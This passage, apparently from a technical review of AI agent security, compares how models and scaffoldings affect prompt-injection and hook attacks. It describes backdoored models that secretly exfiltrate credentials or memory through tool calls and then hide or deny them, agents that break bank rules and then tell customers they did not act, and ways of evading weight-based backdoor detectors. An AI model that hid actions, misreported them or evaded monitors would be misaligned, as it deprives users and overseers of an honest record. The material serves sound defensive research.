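Yang and colleagues carried out both kinds of swap. They built 384 projects containing malicious code that an agent would run during its assigned task, such as fixing a bug and testing the fix. The code stole planted secrets, deleted files, changed security settings or added a way in for the attacker, and an automatic check confirmed the effect. After each project had fooled one agent, the researchers tested it on other combinations of four scaffoldings and twelve models.

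With the scaffolding fixed, changing the model moved the average success rate by 22 to 31 points. With the model fixed, changing the scaffolding moved it by at most 9.1 points for DeepSeek's V4-Flash, 7.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and less than 3 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate in every scaffolding, between 27.6% and 29.4%, while the other three models' rates were always at least 49%.

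The paper gives no confidence intervals. Each of these averages covers about 290 projects, so chance could move one by roughly six points in either direction. That could explain most of the differences between scaffoldings, particularly those under 3 points, but the differences between models are far too large to be due to chance. Some of the detailed results cover only 14 projects, so a single project changes the rate by 7 points.

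Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent's security depends mainly on the model and that the scaffolding only adjusts it. Their results support this for poisoned projects, but not in general. They connected all four scaffoldings to the same tool protocol, which may have removed some of the differences they were trying to measure. They also selected projects that had already fooled an agent, so the rates don't show how often an agent would fall for an ordinary malicious project.

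In the hook study, changing the model made very little difference to the attack success rate in three of the seven scaffoldings. Each ran 40 cases with each of four models. The standard deviation of the success rate across models was zero in Codex CLI, 1.1 points in OpenClaw and 2.5 points in Claude Code. If the outcomes had been independent and had the same odds of success, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points. The smaller spread suggests that the case and the scaffolding determined most outcomes, so that largely the same attacks succeeded whichever model was running.

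The contrast arises because the model has a chance to refuse only one of the attacks. The malicious code in a poisoned project runs only if the agent decides to run the project, and a careful model may read the code first and refuse. Yang and colleagues found that the success rate was 55.7% with GLM-5.2 and 28.4% with the newer GLM-5.3 in the same scaffolding. With a hook, the scaffolding starts the command itself, so even a more careful model cannot prevent it by refusing.

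The model still matters for some hooks. In the other four scaffoldings, the standard deviation across models was between 4.5 and 9.6 points. In OpenHarness, for example, the success rate was 62.5% with GitHub Copilot and 85.0% with Kimi K2.6. Li and colleagues explain that some hooks respond to tool calls, and models differ in when they use tools. A model that never edits a file will never trigger a hook that runs on file edits. With 40 cases per model, some of this variation may also be due to chance.

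Li and colleagues tested the explanation more directly on 50 targets, using Claude Code with DeepSeek's V4-Flash. When the hook did the harm itself, 46 attacks succeeded (92.0%, 95% interval 81.2% to 96.8%). When the hook only added a malicious instruction to the prompt, and the model had to act on it, 28 succeeded (56.0%, with a non-overlapping interval of 42.3% to 68.8%).

The researchers attribute the gap to the need for the model's cooperation, which explains only part of it. In 12 of the 50 cases that depended on the model, the hook never started because it was tied to an event that didn't occur, so the model had nothing to refuse. The attack succeeded in 74% of the other 38 cases, so a lack of cooperation explains at most ten of the 22 failures.

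### One model in several scaffoldings

The scaffolding can also change where an agent is weakest. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, and NemoClaw, Nvidia's version of OpenClaw with restrictions on file and network access.

| Sonnet 4.6 in | Skill files | Email | Web pages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
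| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

Skill files were the most successful attack route in OpenClaw, while email was the most successful in Nanobot. A company that switched between the two and kept the same model might therefore need to change what it protects first. NemoClaw's restrictions did not lower the overall attack success rate, perhaps because many of these attacks put secrets into documents that the agent has permission to write.

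These differences are suggestive at best. The study reports no intervals, but a 95% interval around OpenClaw's 40.0% would run from about 32% to 49%, which includes the overall rates for both of the other scaffoldings. The percentages for Nanobot and NemoClaw also fit 24 cases per channel better than the 40 in the full benchmark. With 24 cases per channel, the count in Nanobot would be 15 for email and 12 for skill files. The change from a 10-point lead for skill files to a 12.5-point lead for email would then have a margin of error of about 35 points.

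Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and scaffolding together. That is reasonable, but their figures also show that the model has a large effect. In OpenClaw, the overall rate ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1, a gap about four times as wide as the one between scaffoldings.

Scaffolding can also cause failures without an attack. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether agents in a simulated bank followed its rules, such as the rule against cancelling a loan after the 14-day withdrawal period. Four open models each handled 156 cases in each of five scaffoldings, for a total of 3,120 conversations. The first scaffolding looked up the relevant facts in advance and asked the model for a single decision. The second let the model call tools step by step with the whole rulebook in its prompt. The other three each changed one thing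 about the second: the model had to search for the rules, the prompt included a long customer history, or a second copy of the model reviewed each action.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handled 82.1% of cases correctly when it had to search for the rules, and 93.6% with the reviewer. The 95% intervals (75% to 87% and 89% to 96%) don't overlap. The change moved it from last to first among the four models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7%, and Huyut found no detectable effect of scaffolding on it.

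The order of the models is much less certain. Neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, and a test for an interaction between model and scaffolding gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Huyut calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive and treats the changes in rank as a warning against testing in only one scaffolding. Averaged over all four models, the scaffoldings differed by just 4.8 points.

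The agent broke a rule in 17.1% of cases when the search did not return the relevant section of the rulebook, compared with 10.3% when it did. Better search could reduce these failures. But the models also miscounted days, and no scaffolding raised the share of loan withdrawals handled correctly above 71%. The reviewer didn't help with these cases, probably because it was the same model and made the same mistake. Huyut recommends using ordinary code for such calculations.

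In 26% of the cases where an agent broke a rule, it also told the customer that it had not taken the action. For example, it might cancel a loan and then say that the deadline for cancelling had passed. Someone who read only the conversation would record a correct refusal. The percentage is approximate because two language models identified the denials, with a human checking a sample, and because the scripted follow-up question may have encouraged agents to deny what they had done. The denials are still a good reason to judge agents by their tool calls.

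Earlier research on scaffolding is mixed. According to Huyut, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models and found that scaffolding explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores. Those tests used questions and answers, so the scaffolding had few actions to permit or block. The study still recommends testing the intended model, prompt and scaffolding together.

Averages can also hide changes in individual cases. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) measured agents' completion rates on 570 tasks, with no attacker involved. Each model ran in its own developer's scaffolding and in a common one, Inspect. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's scaffolding than in Inspect, while Zhipu's GLM scored 6.8 points lower. Alibaba's Qwen completed 134 tasks in only one of its two scaffoldings, 75 in one and 59 in the other. These differences largely cancelled out, so Qwen's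 average changed by under 3 points even though nearly a quarter of its results changed.

### Testing the model alone

In the b3 benchmark, Bazinska and colleagues measure the model's contribution in another way, by keeping everything else constant, including the exact prompt. They describe an agent as a model $m$ that alternates with ordinary processing code. At step $t$ the code builds a prompt $C_t$, the model returns $m(C_t)$, and the code uses that output to build $C_{t+1}$. Because the model keeps no record between calls, $C_t$ contains everything that can affect its next output. The researchers can therefore stop an agent at a dangerous moment, save the prompt, insert an attack and send the result to any model. They call such a moment a threat snapshot.

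The court filing is one of ten such situations in b3. Its test covers only step 4, whether the model writes the harmful email. No search takes place and no message goes out, so the test measures $q$ but not $r$ or $e$.

Each situation comes in three versions: one with a basic system prompt, one with a stronger prompt and often more harmless text, and one in which the same model also acts as a judge of the output. To get realistic attacks, the researchers recruited 947 people for a closed trial of a hacking game. The players submitted 194,331 distinct attempts, of which 10,935 succeeded. The benchmark uses 210 of the strongest, or 21 per situation, and repeats each test five times. A model's vulnerability score is the average over all versions, attacks and repeats:

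$$V(m) = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sum_{\ell=1}^{3} \; \frac{1}{21} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_i} \; \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(a, i, \ell)$$

Here $i$ is the situation, $\ell$ the version, $\mathcal{A}_i$ the set of attacks for that situation, and $s_k$ a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the attack achieved its goal on repeat $k$. Each model's score summarises 3,150 tests. Partial successes also count, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of attacks succeeded.

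Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models available in 2025. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 0.59. Reasoning made most models safer, but larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones. The ranking also changed with the kind of attack, so a model that was good at refusing unauthorised tool calls did not necessarily protect its system prompt well.

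The benchmark's 95% intervals reflect only the variation between repeats of the same tests, not the uncertainty from having chosen these ten situations. When the researchers built ten new situations and adapted the attacks to them, the new ranking of models correlated at 0.75 with the original. The broad order is therefore fairly stable, but a small difference between two models might not hold in other situations.

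Even this design doesn't always isolate the weights. Companies that offer closed models often add filters around them, and b3 measures the model and filters together, while it measures open models without such filters. Closed models' better average scores may therefore come partly from software that an open model's user could add.

Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure how often a company's agent will encounter planted text, or whether the agent's scaffolding would send the email. It also can't detect a hook attack, because the harmful command never appears in the model's output. A company that picked the safest model on the list would still have to check which plugins could add commands to its agent.

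## Trained-in behaviour that needs tools to do harm

A backdoor can make a model produce a harmful tool call instead of a wrong answer. This threat needs both the weights, which make the model write the request, and the scaffolding, which carries it out with the user's permissions. Unlike a prompt injection, a backdoor leaves no planted instruction for an investigator to find, and every email, web page and tool description the agent saw may be harmless.

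Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, built such a model at the security company JFrog. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to request one shell command at the start of any conversation where a shell tool is available. The command reads a secret from the machine and sends it out. The model then answers the user's question and never mentions the command. Training took about three hours on a single Apple computer, and the secret was a fake made for the experiment.

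### Five conditions for harm

Even when a model contains a backdoor of this kind, it can steal data only if five conditions hold at the same time:

1. The trigger occurs.
2. The scaffolding offers a tool that can carry out the trained-in request.
3. The call runs without a check that would stop it.
4. Something valuable is within the tool's reach.
5. A path out exists.

A backdoor that deletes files or alters code needs only the first four.

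Haryati and Zychlinski tested several of these conditions by removing them one at a time. They ran the model in nine set-ups, each with five formats for writing tool calls. When they offered no tool, the model answered normally and requested nothing. When they offered a tool but the machine held no secret, the command ran but sent nothing. When there was no network, the command failed without a visible error. The results were the same in all five formats.

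These quiet failures are a problem for the defender as well as the attacker. A company whose deployment lacks one condition gets no warning that its model is malicious, and a later settings change could supply that condition.

### Why separate tests both pass

The researchers also ran the original Qwen3-8B in the same software. The table shows how often each model requested the stealing command.

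| | No tool offered | Shell tool offered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0 of 6 runs | 0 of 18 runs |
| Backdoored weights | 0 of 5 runs | 40 of 40 runs |

Only one cell shows the behaviour. Write $R$ for the rate in a cell, with $B$ for backdoored and $C$ for clean weights, and 1 or 0 for tools or no tools. The interaction, calculated as in the swap experiments on scaffolding, is

$$I = (R_{B1} - R_{C1}) - (R_{B0} - R_{C0}) = (100 - 0) - (0 - 0) = 100$$

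percentage points, the largest value possible. Without tools, changing the weights makes no difference. With clean weights, adding tools makes no difference. It is therefore meaningless to ask what share of the harm comes from the weights, because replacing the weights removes all of it and so does removing the tool.

If a company tries out a downloaded model in a chat window, without tools, a backdoored model will behave like the original and pass. Testing the scaffolding with a trusted model will also turn up no problem. Both results are correct for the system tested, but neither test covers the backdoored model running in the scaffolding, and the harm appears when someone deploys that combination.

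Five runs without a tool are too few on their own to rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but a further experiment supports the result. In 16 runs the agent had a shell but nothing in the prompt showed this, and the model never requested the command. The backdoor therefore responds to the description of a tool rather than the tool itself, so a tester could describe an imaginary tool to the model and record what it requests.

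That test would have exposed this backdoor, but it would miss one that also requires a particular date or topic. Haryati and Zychlinski made a similar mistake. Their automatic check at first passed a version of the model that worked only with certain prompts, because the check used only prompts of that kind.

Instructions did not stop the model either. The researchers tried four system prompts that forbade unrequested commands, each in five formats, and the model issued the command all 20 times. When they asked afterwards what it had run, it did not disclose the command in any of ten trials.

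### Agents that wait for a date

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the date as a trigger. They took 3,181 conversations in which an assistant does software work through a shell, and made two copies of each. One copy gave an earlier year in the system prompt and kept the original tool calls. The other gave the trigger year and added a call that uploads the user's credentials. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on both sets of copies, and trained a control version of each model on the clean copies alone.

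They produced six backdoored models, some with an extra stage of reinforcement learning. They tested each model on 1,000 new requests containing the trigger year and on the same requests with an earlier year. The backdoored models made the malicious call in 99.6% to 99.9% of triggered conversations and in at most 0.6% of the others. The controls never made it. On ordinary requests, the backdoored models made the right tool call slightly more often than the controls did.

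At the standard setting, where the model always picks its most probable token, no reply mentioned the upload. When the original model was shown the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of replies. The poisoned model learned to say nothing about the upload because the replies in the poisoned examples came from the clean copies, in which no upload had happened. The basic training did not reward secrecy. The malicious call also didn't usually stand out in the log, because at least 95% of the time it came alongside the call the user needed.

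Ordinary benchmarks did little to reveal the backdoors. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models' average scores were within 0.6 points of the original model's. The smaller backdoored models' scores fell by about 6 points, but the control fine-tuned on clean data fell by 7, so the drop came from fine-tuning rather than the poisoned data.

Souly and colleagues had left open whether their finding about a fixed number of poisoned documents would hold for agents. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this in 161 training runs with the smaller model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, however little clean data there was, and success became common at around 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, though, most of the resulting backdoors also fired without the trigger, which would make them easier to notice. Four runs that differed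 only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The same four researchers had published a similar study, *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), in March, six months earlier. *SilentCall* is a separate paper with its own archive entry, and it adds new training data, a second model size and the clean controls. The papers are easy to confuse because both report a figure of 99.6%, which is one model's average over 21 settings for how randomly it picks tokens in *Sleeper Cell* and the lowest result among six models in *SilentCall*.

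The later study, *SilentCall*, also corrects *Sleeper Cell*, which presented reinforcement learning as necessary for hiding the attack. *SilentCall* found that plain fine-tuning was enough. *Sleeper Cell* also suggested a warning sign, because its model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, had fallen from 0.81 to 0.57. But in *SilentCall*, the larger model's score fell from 67.0 to 55.6 when fine-tuned with the backdoor and to 55.3 when fine-tuned without it, so a drop in the score would not distinguish backdoored models from harmless fine-tuned ones.

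### Stored data that leaves in search requests

Many assistants keep a memory of the user and can search the web, and these tools can leak data just as a shell can. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, combined the two in an attack called Back-Reveal. When the trigger occurs, the model calls the memory tool for details such as the user's name, location and contact information. It then sends those details to the attacker's server in what looks like a search request. The server returns useful information on the subject, so the user still gets a helpful answer.

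The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 examples for each trigger along with clean ones. The triggers were combinations of one to five ordinary words from a particular field, such as live streaming or caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, that a user could easily type while asking for help. Models made the memory call and then the outgoing request in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered queries. Single-word triggers also set off the behaviour in about 1% of general queries, and longer ones in 0.3% or fewer. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%.

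The attack can continue because the server controls part of what the model reads next. Its answer can hint at a missing detail, for example by saying that network speed depends on location, so that the model asks where the user lives. It can also contain more trigger words, which the model repeats in its reply. The backdoor can then activate on the next turn even if the user's message contains no trigger.

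Zhang and Pei measured the first theft but only estimated how the leak grows over later turns. They multiplied the 97% chance that the backdoor activates by the chance that the server's text gets past the agent's filters, which was 81% with the stricter of two filters. This gives about a 79% chance of a leak per turn. If each successful turn leaks two of ten personal details, nearly eight would have leaked after five turns.

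This estimate assumes that the user keeps talking and answers every question. Zhang and Pei call it an upper bound and put the total at 2.6 details if the conversation has a 50% chance of continuing usefully at each turn. That figure is also rough, because their formula for it gives about five or six details for a fully cooperative user, not nearly eight. The estimate also treats turns as independent, but if the server's text fails to arrive in one turn, there may be no trigger for the next. The direction of the effect is believable, but measuring its size would take an experiment with real conversations.

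### Three places to poison an agent

In the studies described so far, the attacker trains and publishes the model. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked where else in the supply chain an attacker could plant such a backdoor. Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on traces, step-by-step records of an agent doing tasks. The researchers poisoned this process at three points: the traces, the websites or tools used to collect them, and the base model.

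The experiments used open models of 3 billion to 8 billion parameters on two standard tests, one of customer-service agents that use tools and one of agents that browse the web. The trigger was text in a tool result or hidden in a web page, and the harmful action was leaking confidential user information.

An attacker who supplies traces directly needs to poison only a small share of them. When 2% were poisoned, the agent leaked the information in over 80% of tasks where the trigger appeared.

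Poisoning the collection environment starts with an ordinary prompt injection. A stronger "teacher" agent follows a hidden instruction in a page it visits or a tool it calls, and the developer saves the result as a good example. A smaller agent trained on that example then responds to the trigger without the instruction. The customer-service agent leaked data every time when about 5% of traces were poisoned this way, and the web agent leaked data in 92% of tasks when 2.3% were. The attack began in the scaffolding but had moved into the weights, so removing the hostile page would no longer stop it.

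The third route is to publish a base model that already has the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned two such models on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, half of the traces used to plant those backdoors were poisoned, so the result doesn't show that a backdoor planted by poisoning 2% of traces would last as well.

The poisoned agents also completed tasks more often than the models they started from. After training on traces from the compromised environment, the customer-service agent's task success rose from 23% to 44%, and the web agent's from under 1% to 16%. The starting models had no fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't rule out that the poison reduced performance. A developer might still be pleased with the improvement, because nothing in the agent's score reveals the backdoor.

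### Inspecting the call before it runs

Every attack in this group has to produce a tool call, so a defender can inspect those calls. The monitor in *SilentCall* does so without access to the weights. A small classifier rates each call as safe, worth a warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation that led to each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies it.

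Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 shell calls, of which 3,181 were malicious. It caught all the malicious calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, or about 118. The classifier alone also caught them all but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate calls. The full monitor added about half a second per call on average.

All 3,181 malicious calls were copies of one command placed in different conversations, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would detect other malicious commands. It is still encouraging that the classifier caught a command it had not seen in training. The false-positive rate is better supported because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands.

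Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when malicious calls are rare. Nearly a third of the calls in the test were malicious, but if only one in 10,000 were, the monitor would raise about 173 false alarms for each real one. A company might accept that for an agent that handles important credentials, but a tired reviewer could start approving everything.

Boisvert and colleagues got much less consistent results when they used language models to judge agents' actions. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless cases. Two off-the-shelf guardrail programs did little to stop the attacks in either set of tasks.

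Boisvert and colleagues explain that the harmful action was a call to an outside service, which may be normal and was wrong only given what the user had asked for. The command in *SilentCall* was easier to recognise because it sent credentials to an outside address. Even so, a smaller judging model let two malicious calls through in conversations where the user was asking about cloud credentials and the theft resembled the task.

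### Why the conditions can't simply be multiplied

Five conditions sound like a lot to satisfy at once. Suppose a company has unknowingly installed a backdoored model, and an analyst estimates these chances from how often each condition holds among similar companies:

| Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| The trigger occurs | 50% |
| A suitable tool is offered | 50% |
| The call runs without a check | 40% |
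| Something valuable is within reach | 50% |
| A path out exists | 40% |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.02$$

or a 2% chance of theft. This is correct only if the conditions are independent, so that knowing one holds says nothing about the others. The general rule uses the probability of each condition given the ones before it:

$$P(C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_5) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_5 \mid C_1, \dots, C_4)$$

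Now suppose that 35% of the companies installed the same agent with its default settings, which give it a shell, let it run commands without asking, keep passwords where the shell can read them and leave the network open. The other companies are more careful, so the overall percentages in the table stay the same. At least 35% of companies now meet all four deployment conditions. With a 50% chance of the trigger, the chance of theft is at least 17.5%, almost nine times the first estimate.

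The analyst can't determine which answer is right from the individual percentages, because the joint probability could be anywhere from zero, if no deployment meets all the conditions, to 40%, the frequency of the rarest condition. They need to count the deployments that meet all the conditions.

The conditions are likely to occur together. Haryati and Zychlinski describe tool calls that run without confirmation, secrets the agent can reach and an open network path as "a common default in agent deployments", though they offer no survey. Zhang and Pei point out that popular agent software often bundles memory with web search. A user who approves the search tool usually approves every request it makes, so one click can give the agent a tool, remove the check on each request and let data out over the network.

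An attacker can also design the trigger to coincide with the other conditions. In the JFrog model, the trigger is the presence of the tool, so the first two conditions are the same. If a model is advertised to people who care for relatives with dementia, the users who type the trigger words will have medical and family details in their stored conversations. A trigger set for a later date may activate after users have stopped checking the agent's tool calls. Pallakonda and colleagues note that users may review each call at first and switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable.

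Time raises the risk for rarer triggers too. If a trigger appears in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 5,000 independent conversations is

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The settings usually stay the same between conversations, so a company with open settings is exposed every time the trigger appears. The 50% in the first line of the table may therefore soon be out of date.

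### From laboratory agents to real ones

The main experiments used models with 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading open models of 2026. Haryati and Zychlinski see nothing in their method that depends on size, but say someone should verify this. These studies can't show whether a larger model would retain a planted behaviour more reliably or whether its later safety training would weaken it.

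Their high success rates were also measured under favourable conditions. The researchers knew the triggers and mostly tested on prompts generated the same way as the training data. When Haryati and Zychlinski tried a tool-call format that the model had not seen in training, it issued the command in only two of nine set-ups. Zhang and Pei, like Pallakonda and colleagues, counted an attack as successful when the model wrote the malicious call. This measures what the weights do but gives little evidence of whether a real company's permissions or network rules would have stopped the theft.

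Haryati and Zychlinski cite a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery, which fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for under $50 and ran it in Codex. When a trigger phrase appeared, the agent read credentials from the user's project and sent them out. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines planting the behaviour in pretraining data, which doesn't require control of fine-tuning. It also tests clean models on the same triggers, to avoid mistaking ordinary errors for a backdoor.

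In all these studies, the researchers planted the behaviour themselves. The studies show that such an attack can work and takes few resources, but they don't measure how many published models contain planted behaviour. The closest public case is an upload that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next attempted in Cohere's test. The upload failed because the model had no way to send data out, and the attempt remains unexplained.

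## Controls on the weights and the model package

A company can check a downloaded model before running it, but no single check covers the whole download. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, for which malware scanning is the first line of defence, from behaviour that training has put into the weights. Checks on the files give fairly definite results, unlike checks on the behaviour.

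### Hashes, signatures and ancestry records

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single weight changes the code. To pin a hash, a company records the hash of the version it has tested and refuses to load any file that doesn't match. This prevents a publisher or an intruder from swapping in a different file later, as the attackers in the hook study did with their plugin.

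*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that a hash is only as trustworthy as its source. Someone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash listed beside it, so a match shows only that the file arrived intact.

A digital signature addresses this by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher should hold. Under the model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the publisher signs a list of the package's files and their hashes, so altering either the weights or the chat template invalidates the signature. Checking the signature protects against impostors and tampering on mirror sites. A backdoored file would still have a valid signature if the publisher planted the backdoor or introduced it by unknowingly training on poisoned data. Anyone who stole the publisher's key could also sign any file.

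According to Fogel and colleagues, about 89.5% of the quantized models on Hugging Face are GGUF files, which people redistribute without signatures or any record of who built them. Quantizing also changes the file, so the developer's hash no longer matches. A signature from whoever quantized the model would show only that the file came from them. A company can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's signed original and quantizing it in-house.

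Ancestry records show which model a file descends from and who has fine-tuned or merged it since. When the publisher doesn't supply a record, tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Tanveer cites, check the metadata, the tokenizer and patterns in the weights for evidence of ancestry. An investigator who knows a model's parent can compare the file with the original, though knowing the parent doesn't show that either model is harmless.

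### Formats, custom code and the chat template

Using safetensors instead of pickle and leaving the option to trust remote code off stops a model package from running its own Python code. These controls are dependable because they remove a capability rather than detect attacks, but they don't cover the weights' behaviour or the chat template.

Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the template from a GGUF file and compares it line by line with the one in the developer's own repository. A company can run this check automatically before any model loads. The check also catches partly disguised backdoors, since any added block shows up as a difference. It needs a trustworthy original, and Fogel and colleagues think legitimate changes are too common for the method to work across a whole platform. The check is easier for a single company, which can compare the file as downloaded, before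 making its own changes, and then track those changes like any other code.

Fogel and colleagues suggest that platforms scan for templates that search the user's messages for a particular string and then add instructions to the system prompt. Such a scanner would have caught their own poisoned files, but an attacker could evade it by encoding the string or scattering the logic. Human review may be practical because the GGUF files on Hugging Face share only about 3,000 templates, so reviewers could read each template once and label every file that uses it.

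### Behavioural tests and the number of possible triggers

A package can pass all these checks and still contain a backdoor in its weights. The simplest way to look for one is to run the model under varied conditions and record what it does. Earlier cases suggest what to vary. CrowdStrike found R1's insecure code by changing one phrase about the customer, a particular year triggered the models in *SilentCall*, and the description of a shell tool triggered JFrog's model.

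If a tester chooses 50 topics, 20 dates and 10 sets of tools, trying every combination takes 10,000 tests. By rotating the tool sets, the tester can cover every pair of values, such as each topic with each date, in 1,000 tests. A backdoor that depends on one or two of these factors will have at least one chance to appear. One that needs a specific topic, date and tool set together has a 10% chance of being tested, and only if all three are on the tester's lists.

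Phrases are much harder to test exhaustively. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^3$, or 125 trillion, sequences of three tokens. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which sums up a multi-year programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concludes that there are too many possible text inputs for traditional detection methods to be computationally feasible for large language models.

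A trigger can also be something other than a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that responds to pieces of text spread across a conversation and another that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. Testing the original download can't expose the second kind, because no one has fine-tuned the model yet.

Some backdoors also fire without their trigger, which helps testers find them. In *Sleeper Cell*, Pallakonda and colleagues' model made the malicious call in 0.7% of untriggered conversations on average, and in 2.2% at one setting. At 0.7%, a tester who ran 500 ordinary tasks would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one such call, even without knowing that the trigger was a date. The tester would have to record the tool calls, because the model was trained to hide them in its replies. A more careful attacker could probably make untriggered calls rarer.

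### Comparing the weights with a clean copy

Defenders who examine the weights directly don't have to guess a backdoor's trigger. Tanveer's November 2026 study covers both planting backdoors and looking for them. The planting experiments used 18 models from 14 architecture families, with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. Tanveer changed selected weights directly, without any poisoned training examples, until a trigger produced a chosen output. This worked in 11 of the 18 models under at least one setting.

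The most striking case was an edit to Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, that took under six minutes and changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.8 billion. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most probable next token matched the original's at every position, so a tester comparing outputs on those prompts would have seen almost no difference. Comparing the weights made the edit obvious, because one row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

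Harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of a Llama model on poisoned data and another on clean data. Both copies differed from the original in 196 blocks of weights, and their largest outliers were 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations. The same rule flagged both copies, so it could detect the changes but not whether they were malicious.

Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean original. It feeds the model rare and special tokens in various contexts, then searches the output for tool requests without running them. Tanveer tried it on 22 models, separate from the 18 used in the planting experiments. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it cleared none. Tanveer had adjusted the rules using these same models, so the scanner could perform worse on new ones. The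 paper therefore recommends using it to decide which models to investigate first, not to approve a model as clean.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and reads part of the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The idea is that a model trained to notice a token must have changed how it processes that token. Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between the suspect's weights and a trusted copy's at some layer, and $x_k$ the trusted base model's internal representation of token $k$ there. The size of the change for that token is

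$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert$$

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ fails because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others whatever the training data. Rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in a set of clean fine-tunes, whose mean is $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $s(k)$:

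$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

After the method discards punctuation and short fragments, the token with the highest $z$ was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. An investigator who knows one word of the trigger phrase can guess the rest far more easily than someone starting from 50,000 tokens.

Khilar then broke the method in two ways. One attacker left the first 13 layers out of the backdoor training and filled them with random changes of a normal size. The method missed all eight of these models, and every backdoor still worked. The other attacker added a term to the training loss that penalized high values of the detector's statistic. The method again failed every time, and the penalty did not weaken the backdoor or reduce ordinary accuracy. Even with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each network, so a better way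 of combining the layers might recover this evidence.

Both base models in the main result have well under a billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to inspect. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis works best on small models with clean references and degrades significantly on large, complex ones. Khilar cites proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs certain simple networks can give them backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. These proofs rule out a general guarantee that inspection will work, but they don't cover ordinary language models, and backdoors learned from poisoned data may be easier to detect than ones built by hand.

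### Recovering the trigger by running the model

Reese and colleagues had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it needs much more computation. Microsoft's 2026 scanner narrows the search by extracting training data from the model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that backdoored models memorise many of their poisoned examples, including the trigger.

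The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks tokens.
2. It groups the outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores short sequences from those strings as possible triggers.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

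The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x)$$

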